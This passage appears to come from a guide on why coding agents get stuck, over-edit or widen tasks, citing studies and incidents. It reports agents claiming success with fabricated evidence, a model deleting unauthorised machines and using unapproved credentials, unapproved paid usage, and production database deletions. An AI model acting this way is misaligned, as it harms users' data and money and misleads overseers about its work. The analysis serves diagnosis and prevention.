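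An agent can become less reliable at following a rule during a long run, even when the rule is still in its context. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code warns that performance degrades as the context window fills. Stuck runs tend to be long, so the agent may be least reliable at following the limit when it needs to stop.

### Rewriting "keep going until it is fixed"

Suppose a user writes, "The test test_invoice_total is failing. Keep going until it is fixed." It isn't clear whether "it" means the test or the bug, and an agent could make the test pass by deleting it. The sentence also doesn't limit which files the agent may change, and the only way to finish is to succeed. A fuller instruction might read:

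> Fix the bug that makes test_invoice_total fail. You are finished when that test passes and every test that passed before you started still passes. Do not edit, skip or delete tests. If you think the test is wrong, stop and tell me why. You may edit files in the billing folder. If the fix needs a change anywhere else, tell me what and why before you make it. Leave other problems alone and list them at the end. Make routine, reversible choices yourself, but ask before you delete data, change permissions or push code. An attempt is an edit meant to fix the bug, followed by a run of the test. After each attempt, write its number, the cause you suspected and the result in attempts.md. Stop after three failed attempts, even if you have another idea. If a command fails for a reason that may be temporary, retry it once; this does not count as an attempt. Stop sooner if you need access that only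 I can give you. If you stop without finishing, undo your failed edits. Then tell me which test fails, its output, what you tried, what each attempt ruled out and what you need from me.

The finish condition depends on test results, which the agent can observe, rather than on its confidence. It also requires tests that already passed to keep passing, but doesn't require the agent to fix old failures elsewhere. The second paragraph covers a bug whose cause is outside the billing folder, so the agent doesn't have to choose between widening the task and giving up.

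The third paragraph keeps the useful part of the persistence instruction. Without it, an agent that reads several rules about stopping might start asking about small choices such as variable names. Retrying after temporary failures guards against the kind of premature stop that Chen and colleagues saw.

The final report is worth specifying because a stuck agent may describe its progress too favourably. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends having the model check every claim of progress against a tool result. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The report also reduces the work wasted when the agent stops, because the user or a new agent can skip the causes already ruled out.

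If the billing folder turns out to be read-only, this instruction lets the agent stop without using up its three attempts. If the bug is just hard, the agent may stop too early, but the user can read the report and allow three more attempts, so the run is delayed but not lost. Three is a placeholder, and a team with quick tests and difficult bugs may want a higher number.

Before using such an instruction, the developer should remove any sentence in the system prompt that tells the agent never to stop, because the model may not rank the two rules correctly. OpenAI recommends building an evaluation to check whether a change to a prompt helps. For a stopping rule, the evaluation needs both tasks the agent cannot finish and tasks it usually finishes late in a run, because the strictest limit would always look best if every task were impossible for the agent.

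## Recognising repeated failing fixes

A prompt can't rule out failure loops, so anyone who runs an agent has to be able to recognise one in the trajectory. Looking for repeated commands isn't enough, because some loops never repeat a command exactly. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) also found repeated actions in successful runs, so it treats repetition as a sign that an agent may need help rather than as proof of failure.

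### Identical calls

The simplest sign is an agent making the same tool call with the same arguments several times in a row. Researchers count these repeats differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers tests of agents on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks, counts three or more consecutive turns. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts a streak only while the arguments are identical to the byte, so moving on to the next part of a long file ends the streak. The study also looks for agents that alternate between two calls, which a count of consecutive repeats would miss.

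An agent waiting for a slow build may run the same status command ten times, which looks like a failure loop. The two differ in whether the result could have changed between calls. The build may have finished since the last check, but a file that nobody has edited will have the same contents on the tenth reading.

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, measured how often agents repeat themselves. They labelled how each action related to the one before in 40 runs from each of three agents, with about ten successful runs per agent. For RepairAgent, 11.3% of consecutive pairs were repeats in failed runs, against 5.3% in successful ones. The figures were 7.3% and zero for AutoCodeRover, and 1.3% and 0.5% for OpenHands. Repetition was more common in failed runs for all three, though ten successes per agent is a small sample. Even in failed runs, at least 88%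 of pairs were not repeats, so a search for identical calls would find only part of the problem.

### The same error after small edits

An agent repeating a failing fix changes the code a little each time and gets the same error. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two runs on a one-line bug in Django, a Python web framework. Both used the same harness, SWE-agent, and took almost the same number of actions. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

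An agent that is making progress on a hard bug can look much like this for a while. On another task, two agents each took 32 steps. The one using Kimi K2 read the code first, went through a series of failing patches and then got a test to pass. The one using GPT-4 started editing at the first step and never recovered. The two would have been hard to tell apart from their failing patches alone.

Comparing the errors, rather than the edits, helps show whether an agent is stuck. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that judges this. The prompt lists changing failures, a narrower problem and new hypotheses as signs of progress. For example, if a test that used to crash now fails because a total is wrong by one cent, the agent is probably making progress.

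Switching tools is weak evidence that an agent is no longer stuck. Under the criteria in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), an agent is still stuck if it switches tools but keeps the same ineffective aim, and it may not be stuck if it uses the same tool for a new purpose.

### Repairs aimed at the wrong cause

An agent with a wrong diagnosis may get a new error after every edit, so neither its commands nor its errors repeat. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that made a division of polynomials return the wrong answer. The coding agents OpenHands and Prometheus both reproduced the bug and blamed the way the code handled symbols. Their fixes caused new errors, which they patched with more code. Prometheus never reconsidered its diagnosis. OpenHands eventually got the output it expected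 from its own tests, but its patch failed the official test. Another agent, SWE-agent, suspected the type of division instead and fixed the bug.

The sign of repeated failing fixes is an explanation that stays the same while the errors change. This explanation usually appears in the agent's reasoning, so a log that records only commands may not show it.

A run that fixes several real faults in sequence can look like a run of failing fixes, because both produce a stream of new errors. Correcting an import, for example, may reveal a missing package, and installing the package may reveal the bug itself. One way to tell the two kinds of run apart is to check whether undoing the agent's edits would remove the latest error. If it would, the agent is probably repairing damage from its earlier fixes.

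*Failure as a Process* gives an example of a wrong diagnosis that is easy to spot. An agent had to create a shared folder, but its first command failed because sudo, a program for running commands as administrator, was not installed. Its next command had two parts. The first created the folder without sudo, and the second tried to use sudo to add a group of users. The only error was again that the system could not find sudo. The shell runs the second part only if the first succeeds, so the folder now existed. The agent instead concluded that it had no permission to create the folder, tried sudo twice more, and built the folder somewhere else. Its final check passed, but it tested the wrong folder.

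Working in the right file doesn't show that an agent has found the right cause. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only a small fix but that none of their 19 agents solved. The best agent on each task always found the right file, but in ten of the 12 it misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged, often by treating a symptom.

### Fixes without a test

Bouzenia and Pradel list repeated fixes with no test in between as another warning sign, which they saw mainly in OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. The agent edits a function, then edits it again without running anything that could show whether the first edit worked.

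RepairAgent's harness requires a test after every fix, but this helps only if the agent reads the result correctly. In one run, the agent had a plausible fix, tried to refine it and submitted an empty edit by mistake. It claimed that all tests had passed, then said at the next step that the bug was still there. A correct patch was available at step 6, but the run continued to step 38.

Several edits without a test are normal when they form a single change. An agent that renames a function in six files gains little from running the tests after the first file, because the other five will break until it updates them too. The warning sign is a series of untested edits in which later edits revise earlier ones.

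Across the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that spent more of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.50. But Trae, using the Doubao model, solved about 78% of tasks and spent almost no steps on validation. The version of AutoCodeRover that Bouzenia and Pradel studied had no testing stage, so its lack of tests reflects its design rather than the model's behaviour.

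### What agents do after a run has gone wrong

*Failure as a Process*, published in July 2026, measures how much work these patterns waste. It uses tasks from Terminal-Bench and combines three harnesses (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2) with seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. The researchers took about 71% of their data from published runs and produced the rest. They kept 89 tasks that allowed a comparison across all 21 combinations, which gave them 1,794 usable runs, including 1,184 failures.

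Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run. Two people then reviewed the whole trajectory and settled every label. They agreed closely on the main labels, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). But both reviewed a draft by the same model, so its mistakes could have influenced them in the same direction.

For every failed run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of failure. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, each one turn long. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, while the first visible sign typically came around step 16. "Past recovery" is a judgement made in hindsight, and the researchers don't claim that the agent couldn't have recovered.

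A failing run may therefore show none of the signs above for a long time. In one run, a command to change folder failed at step 2 without printing an error. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and no problem was visible until step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

Most decisive errors (57.9%) came from misusing information the agent already had or could have checked. Acting on an unverified assumption was the largest single cause, at 30.7%. Missing knowledge and missing skill together accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest. This supports checking a stuck agent's diagnosis before assuming that the task is beyond its ability.

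The researchers also classified each failed run by the behaviour that took up most of its steps after the point of no recovery. They counted every step after that point as waste.

| Main behaviour after the point of no recovery | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
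| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up promptly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents wasted the most steps in total by repairing the wrong problem, but they wasted more steps per run when they repeated the same approach. Runs that repeated an approach wasted nearly twice as many steps as the average failed run, compared with about 1.6 times as many for runs that repaired the wrong problem. The median was lower for runs that repeated an approach, so a few very long loops probably account for their higher average.

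The study also reports that 82% of failures "continue executing without actual progress". This is a share of the failed runs, namely all except the 18% that gave up promptly. As a share of every run in the dataset, successes included, it would be about 54%. Nor does it measure how often agents get into failure loops, because it includes runs that mainly performed useless checks or fabricated a success. The two behaviours closest to a failure loop, in the first two rows of the table, cover just under two fifths of the failed runs and about two thirds of the waste. (The same study gives 82% as the precision of a monitor that tried to spot lost runs, which is a separate result.)

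Errors alone did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But among runs with such signals, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Bouzenia and Pradel found something similar in RepairAgent, where a result had no influence on the next action 6.5% of the time in failed runs and 0.9% in successful ones. Annotators who know how a run ended may be more likely to see a sensible response in a success, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, it seems more useful to watch whether an error changes what the agent does next than to count errors.

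The study leaves out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, which probably included some of the longest failure loops. Its models are also at least a generation old, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

### Why a long run proves little

Majgaonkar and colleagues compared successful and failed trajectories for OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed trajectories were longer on average in all six comparisons, by 12.6% (SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite) to 82.5% (OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified). Rombaut points out that the agents used different models, so SWE-agent's smaller gap may be unrelated to its harness. This affects the comparison of failures with successes less, because that comparison is made within each agent.

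Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so failed runs would tend to be longer even if no agent wasted a step. Their length therefore doesn't show that the agents failed because they persisted too long.

Failure can also make a run longer, because an agent that hasn't found a fix may continue until it reaches a limit. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 steps and its failed runs averaged 40, the maximum its harness allows. AutoCodeRover normally stops once it has applied a patch, and its successful and failed runs were about equally long.

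Mehtiyev and Assunção tested the effect of task difficulty using 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that had all attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But they also compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs were longer on 63% of those tasks, and averaged 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

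This doesn't show that persistence helps, because the better agents may simply take more steps. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data can't show what happens when the same agent works longer on the same task. Running one agent on a task many times, with different limits, would come closer to answering that.

A long run is worth inspecting, but its length is a poor reason to call it a failure. The longest SWE-agent trajectory that Majgaonkar and colleagues recorded on SWE-bench Lite succeeded after 537 steps, while the longest failed one had 351.

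### Loops that the harness causes

In most of the examples so far, the model caused the repetition, but the harness can also cause a loop. Checking what the model received before the repeat helps identify the source. If the prompt included the failed result and the model requested the same action anyway, the model is the likelier cause. The harness is probably at fault if it left out the error, sent the same prompt again or kept running after a request to stop.

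It isn't always clear from the logs whether the model or the harness caused a repeated failure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes an agent that said it was giving up, requested a tool called "give_up", and then did the same on another turn. The study treats this as stalled reasoning by the model. But a working give-up tool would presumably have ended the run the first time, so the harness may not have carried out the request.

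Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for the causes of such loops in source code. Their tool, IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), examines a Python program without running it:

1. It records the program's loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and growing data, including connections that an agent framework creates behind the scenes.
2. It joins these into a graph and searches for cycles, meaning paths that can lead back to where they started.
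3. It keeps the cycles that the agent can reach and that make costly calls or add to stored data such as the message history.
4. It checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, and neither does a limit on an inner part of the cycle if the outer part can restart it.

The researchers ran this process on 6,549 open-source agent projects, which left 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those, from 47 projects, by hand. Of the 68, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were cycles of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. Most of the rest were workflows or messages that could keep sending the program back to an earlier stage.

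One of the projects, LiteRAG, prompts a model for a plan. If the program can't parse the answer, it discards the error and prompts again, with no limit on retries. Because the model never sees the error, it is unlikely to answer differently. In an NVIDIA virtual assistant, the program responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calling the model again. Each retry makes the prompt longer, and there is no retry limit here either.

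The 68 findings are places where a run could continue without limit, not runs that did. The researchers confirmed a finding only if it lacked an effective limit, so even the ordinary agent cycle counts as a failure if it continues for as long as the model requests tools and nothing caps it. The projects were agent applications in general, not just coding agents. IAL-Scan can't detect an agent that keeps repairing the wrong cause, because that depends on what the model does during a run, so Hou and colleagues exclude such cases.

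A model and a harness can also produce a loop together. *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a post on Cursor's forum about a version from August 2026, reports that the agent read the same 60 lines of a file dozens or hundreds of times. The loop began immediately after the harness summarised the conversation and continued until the user stopped the run. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that this was not intended and that the team was tracking it. The report is unverified. The user could not reproduce the problem reliably, and parts of the post are still unfilled template text.

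If the account is accurate, the agent may have first reread the file because the summary had dropped its contents. That doesn't easily explain the later rereads, since each result should have gone back into the prompt. Either the model ignored the results, or the harness failed to pass them on or kept leaving them out of its summaries. The user's description fits all three explanations, and we could distinguish them only with a record of the prompts sent to the model.

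## Recognising thrashing and excessive rewriting

Even an agent that keeps to its task may thrash, for example by alternating between fixes that undo each other, or it may repair a small defect by replacing far more code than necessary. Excessive rewriting shows up in the final diff, the list of lines added and removed, but alternating fixes may leave almost no trace there.

### Fixes that undo each other

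Suppose a billing program charges a $5 late fee when an invoice is more than 30 days old (`days > 30`). Two tests cover an invoice exactly 30 days old. One expects a $5 fee, because the contract says the fee applies from day 30. The other expects no fee, because the help page promises 30 free days. The agent changes `>` to `>=`, and the first test passes but the second fails. It changes the line back, and the results swap.

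Both tests give the function the same input but expect different amounts, so the agent can't pass both, however many times it tries, unless it cheats by deleting a test or making the code detect which test is running. Someone has to decide when the fee starts and correct the test that disagrees.

If the second test were for a customer with a longer grace period, a condition on customer type would satisfy both requirements, and an agent that kept alternating would have missed that solution. A reviewer who sees alternating fixes should therefore check whether the requirements specify different results for the same input.

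The conflict can also be about the design of the code. In *I Let Agents Write My Code*, Bondarchuk describes a pipeline in which Codex writes code, a second model reviews it and a third decides whether to send it back. (The account dates from March 2026, according to *AI Agent Stuck in a Fix-Break-Revert Loop*, an advertisement on codepipelines.pages.dev for a tool that writes specifications.) The behaviour and architecture sections of his specification put the same piece of logic in different places. Codex followed the behaviour section, and the reviewer objected that this violated the architecture. Codex then followed the architecture section, but the reviewer objected that the behaviour was missing, so Codex went back to its original change.

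This went on for four iterations before Bondarchuk admitted to himself what was happening. He added a model call that reads the whole history of reviews and diffs, which identified a likely inconsistency between the two sections. He corrected the specification in two minutes, and the next attempt succeeded.

The harness probably made the problem harder to notice. Bondarchuk says each request to Codex contained only the specification and the latest feedback, so Codex had no record of having tried the same change before. Such a record couldn't have resolved the contradiction, but it might have let Codex report it.

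Anthropic suggests prompting the model to tell the user if a task is infeasible or a test is incorrect, instead of working around it. This is the right response to the late-fee tests. To stop Claude Opus 4.6 from overthinking, Anthropic also suggests prompting it to choose an approach and revisit it only if new information directly contradicts its reasoning. That could stop an agent from switching between two workable designs. But every late-fee test failure looks like contradicting information, so the agent could follow the prompt and still keep alternating.

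### Four measures, with an example

Suppose the agent edits the late-fee line five times before its run ends, leaving it at `>=`. The team then decides that the fee does start on day 30, and corrects the second test to expect no fee on day 29. The reference patch (the known correct fix) replaces one line, which counts as one line removed and one added.

A second agent gets the original code and the corrected tests. It fixes the comparison, but also rewrites the function, adds date validation in a new file and moves the fee into a settings file.

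| Measure | Alternating run | Rewriting run |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added or removed in the final diff | 2 | 44 |
| Size relative to the reference patch | 1 times | 22 times |
| Lines added during the run | 5 | 41 |
| Added lines later removed in the run | 4 (80%) | 0 |
| Files touched | 1 | 3 |
| Test results that flipped | 10 | 1 |

The alternating run ends with exactly the reference patch, so a reviewer who saw only the final diff would find nothing wrong. The problem is visible in the removed lines and the tests that flipped between passing and failing. In the rewriting run, it is visible in the size of the patch and the number of files. Counting removed lines and flips requires saving a copy of the code after each edit and running the same tests on every copy.

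Comparing a patch's size with that of a reference patch can penalise a valid alternative fix, and can exaggerate small differences when the reference is only one line long. Automatic reformatting can also inflate a patch's size. A small patch isn't necessarily good, since an agent can produce the smallest patch by changing nothing. It makes sense to compare sizes only among patches that pass the tests.

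An agent can remove a large share of the lines it adds and still be working well. It may add lines that print a variable's value while it looks for a bug, then delete them, or it may rightly undo a failed fix. The warning sign is an agent bringing back code it has already rejected. A bad run can also have a low share of removed lines, if the agent leaves every failed fix in place and adds another on top.

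The number of files changed is the weakest of the four measures, because renaming a widely used function can legitimately touch forty files, and an agent can rewrite a whole function within a single file. The measure is still useful when the reviewer already knows that the defect is local.

Flips can come from flaky tests or a half-finished refactor. Their absence is weak evidence that the code is correct, because a defect present from the start causes no flips. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build features in stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code, without telling them whether a stage had passed. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. Among features whose new behaviour worked, only 3.3% had broken something that worked before, whereas errors carried over from earlier stages appeared in 72.9%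 of failed later stages.

### How much more than necessary models rewrite

To measure excessive rewriting, Zhu, Lim and Kan (*When Models Edit Too Much*, 2026) put one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, correct Python functions. They kept only bugs that made the original tests fail. Undoing the inserted change is a known minimal fix, and about half of these fixes change a single token (a unit of code such as a name or an operator).

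Their main measure is the excess edit distance:

excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and the correct fix replaces one, while the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Zhu and colleagues found an average excess of 0.195 across 50 model settings when the prompt only asked for a fix.

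In one case, a one-line change would have passed all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation and code to handle missing values. The other models that reliably solved this task varied widely in how many lines they added, and the lowest median was two.

The measure seems to reflect what reviewers care about. Three experienced developers compared pairs of working fixes, and when they reached a decision, the fix they found easier to review had the lower excess about 95% of the time. In a separate check of 100 fixes with high excess, about 82% of the cases that could be decided contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternatives.

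Large rewrites were not a sign that the bug was hard. Of the bug types most associated with over-editing, errors in slice bounds, which select part of a list, had both the highest pass rate (87%) and the largest excess (0.353). Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-token bug may lead a model to treat the surrounding code as unsafe. Among 530 working fixes with a very high excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% solved the task again instead of repairing the existing solution. GPT-5.5, one of the models that over-edited, devised and applied these categories, although five other models applied them consistently.

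Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's excess at high effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed. More reasoning helped only some models.

Training can also reduce over-editing. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for passing tests during training, its working fixes had an average excess of 0.189 on types of bug it had not trained on. When they added a penalty for unnecessary edits, the excess fell to 0.050 and the pass rate was slightly higher. This suggests that rewarding only correct code can do little to discourage unnecessary edits, although commercial developers may train their models differently.

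### Code decay over repeated edits

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. Each of its 36 problems begins with a specification for a new program, then adds requirements in stages, with 196 stages across all the problems. The agent starts each stage with its earlier code but no memory of the previous conversation, and it never sees the tests. None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem.

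They measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than 10 independent paths through them. They score each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths (its cyclomatic complexity) by the square root of its length in lines. For example, suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function scores 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones score 20 each, or 80 together. Only the large function has more than 10 paths, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

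Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion also rose in 53% of those repositories, so some decay is normal in human projects. The comparison is rough because the agents were writing new programs to a series of specifications, while many of the repositories were established projects.

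Most of this decay doesn't look like excessive rewriting. The proportion of lines agents changed fell from 97.4% early in a problem to 29.5% late, though a growing program would lower that figure by itself. In one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. It wrote nearly identical blocks of code for seven command-line options instead of moving the shared part into a helper function. A reviewer who demanded the smallest patch at every stage could encourage this, because adding another block is often a smaller edit than reorganising the function.

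Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt listing forms of verbosity and over-engineering to avoid. With GPT-5.5, it reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages passing every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share fell by 1.5 points with GPT-5.4 and did not fall with GPT-5.3 Codex. The baseline was each model's best run with the plain prompt, which may exaggerate the drops. Code quality still generally declined from stage to stage under the new prompt, but from a better starting point.

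### Whether being stuck leads to larger rewrites

There is little evidence that agents rewrite more code as their fixes keep failing. Zhu and colleagues allowed each model only one response, so the models over-edited before they had failed at anything. Orlanski and colleagues hid the test results from their agents, as did Wang and colleagues, so neither study shows how agents respond to seeing those tests fail repeatedly. Bondarchuk describes a run in which an agent repeated its changes, but does not mention the changes getting larger.

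A better test would be to run the same agent many times on each task and compare the size of its next edit after one, two and three failures. Without such evidence, a large rewrite is a reason to inspect the diff, but it doesn't show that the agent was stuck.

### Vendor guidance against over-engineering

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Its suggested prompt tells the model to make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary, and gives specific rules:

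- Don't clean up the code around a bug fix.
- Don't add comments or type annotations to code that the task didn't change.
- Don't add error handling for situations that can't happen. Check input only where it enters from users or outside systems.
- Don't create helper functions for one-time operations or design for hypothetical future needs.

The rule about error handling addresses the most common pattern that Zhu and colleagues found. Anthropic recommends similar text for Fable 5, and adds that the model shouldn't use compatibility code to preserve old behaviour when it can simply change the code. This advice makes sense inside one application, but it could break other people's programs that depend on the old behaviour.

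Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* suggests telling the model that if it sees a better approach, it should say so in a sentence and continue with the task as asked. The user can then decide whether a redesign is worth reviewing. OpenAI gives less direct advice for GPT-5.5, telling developers to be explicit with coding agents about code reuse, expected tests and what counts as an acceptable result.

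Cognition, Devin's developer, built the Frontier Code benchmark because existing benchmarks rewarded code that passed tests but wouldn't survive in a real codebase. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the previous Opus model scored around 10% on the benchmark's hardest subset and Fable 5 about 30%. This suggests progress on code quality, but the source is a promotional customer story and the scores don't measure unnecessary rewriting separately.

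Anthropic gives no measurements for its prompts against over-engineering. The single sentence that Zhu and colleagues tested has better evidence for small bug fixes and is easy to try first. For a program that an agent will extend many times, the longer list is closer to what Orlanski and colleagues tested. A team that adopts the list should check that the agent still passes as many tests, and should make clear that the rule against one-time helpers doesn't forbid a helper for code that appears seven times.

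## Recognising a task the agent has widened

An agent widens a task when it makes a change the user neither requested nor authorised. This differs from excessive rewriting, in which the agent makes a requested change larger than it needs to be. Widening can be hard to recognise because even a small bug fix takes many steps that the user never mentions, and most of them are fine.

### Three questions about an extra step

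For any step the user didn't mention, a reviewer can ask whether it was necessary for the request, whether it was authorised, and whether it can be undone.

The answer about authorisation decides whether the agent widened the task. A step the user explicitly allowed is within scope, but one the user ruled out isn't, even if the request can't succeed without it. When the user said nothing either way, the other two answers help show what the user would have accepted. The user has normally given implied permission for a necessary step that is easy to undo, but not for an unnecessary step. If a step is necessary but hard to undo, the agent should ask first.

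Whether a step is necessary depends on what the user wanted. A step can clear the latest error message without helping to fulfil the request.

| Extra step | Necessary? | Authorised? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a caller so that the fix compiles | Yes | Usually implied | Yes |
| Refactoring a neighbouring module | No | No | Yes, until other work depends on it |
| Changing a production setting to get past an error | Rarely | Only if the user said so | The setting, but perhaps not its effects |
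| Starting new agents | Rarely | Depends on the user and the harness | Not the money already spent |

Updating the code that calls a corrected function is clearly part of the task, because the fix fails without that update. But if customers' programs also call the function, the agent can't update those programs and should ask before making a change that would break them.

Refactoring a neighbouring module fails the first question even if the tests pass. Pan points out in *The Agent That Wouldn't Stop* that an agent doesn't know which files belong to another team, or that a parameter it renames for clarity is part of a public interface. The user can undo the refactoring through version control only if they notice it and can separate it from the fix.

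Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a nightly report. The database cancels the report's query because it runs too long, so the agent raises the time limit on the production database. The report now works, but the user only asked for a change to the report, and a faster query might have worked too. Someone can restore the old limit in seconds, but that won't help customers whose orders failed overnight because slow queries were holding up the database.

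A setting can determine whether an agent may start other agents. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex by default gives the model a hint not to start subagents. Its "proactive" mode tells the model that any earlier instruction to wait for the user's request no longer applies. Starting subagents is authorised in that mode, but someone other than the person paying may have chosen the setting.

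A single run can involve hundreds of subagents. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compared one run with 352 subagents and another with 360. The second consumed 2.6 times as much, which the user blamed on each subagent starting with a copy of a long earlier conversation.

Permission to start a subagent doesn't cover everything the subagent might do. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that subagents inherit the user's current sandbox policy, which restricts what an agent can access. If a subagent needs a new approval and nobody is available to give it, the action fails and Codex reports the error to the parent agent. A subagent can stay within these limits and still do work that is irrelevant to the request.

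### Stuck agents and finished agents

An agent can widen a task because it is stuck or because it has already finished. A reviewer can usually tell which by finding the first out-of-scope step in the trajectory and checking what came just before it.

A stuck agent has usually just met an error or a refusal. Its next steps go after the obstacle, so they can look necessary, and the question about authorisation is the one most likely to expose the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two such runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, from OpenAI's internal use:

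- A user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.
- A remote job couldn't read its files. The user had asked the model to keep the job running, and the model did so by using stored credentials that the user hadn't authorised it to use.

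In the first run, the model didn't even do what the user wanted, because deleting the wrong machines leaves the right ones in place.

A blocked agent can also widen the task by spending money. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, another forum post, describes a large image and video job that a user split across ten Codex sessions. When one session reached the user's subscription limit, it switched to paid usage that the user hadn't approved. The user reports 1,917 requests and about $453 in charges in one day. This is one person's account, but it shows why an instruction to finish a job shouldn't count as permission to spend money on it.

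When an agent has finished its task, it has usually just seen a test pass. Pan gives an invented example in which an agent fixes a flaky test by the third minute. It then reads nearby files, improves a helper function that the test never used, renames a parameter and starts another refactor. The final diff covers twelve files and 400 lines. None of the edits after the fix was necessary, though each may be harmless and there is no error to draw attention to them. Pan suggests recording how many tool calls an agent makes after it has succeeded and how many files it touches that the task did not name.

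Some of those later calls may be legitimate checks, so a count alone doesn't show that the task has grown.

The two kinds of run need different instructions. A stuck agent needs a way to report the obstacle and stop, while an agent that has finished the task needs a clear end point and somewhere to list its other ideas. An instruction to stop once the tests pass doesn't help an agent whose tests never pass.

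Some agents widen a task because they read the request too broadly from the start, not because they are stuck or have finished. The extra steps are mixed in with the requested ones. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents*, the user asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to tidy up a folder. It deleted all five files: two junk files, two project files and an old file holding the only copy of the production passwords.

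### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a production database. *Overeager Coding Agents* cites the incident as a case of unrequested action and reports that the agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. It also cites a 2026 migration at the company PocketOS, in which a Cursor agent running a Claude model erased the production database and a backup stored on the same volume.

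An unauthorised deletion counts as over-persistence under the earlier definition, which includes work that is no longer within the request. But the word suggests an agent that kept trying for too long, and both deletions can be explained without that. According to the title of the customer's post about PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. A limit on turns or spending would probably not stop something so quick, but requiring approval for destructive commands could.

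"Scope widening through a destructive action" is a safer description of the database deletion at Replit than "over-persistence". Over-persistence would be a fair description of the whole run if the agent had failed at something else and deleted the database while trying to force its way through, but *Overeager Coding Agents* reports only the outcome, which isn't enough to establish this.

### How often agents exceed their scope

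Few researchers have measured scope creep in coding agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only one paper, *Overeager Coding Agents*, in its category for measurements of scope creep and overeager action.

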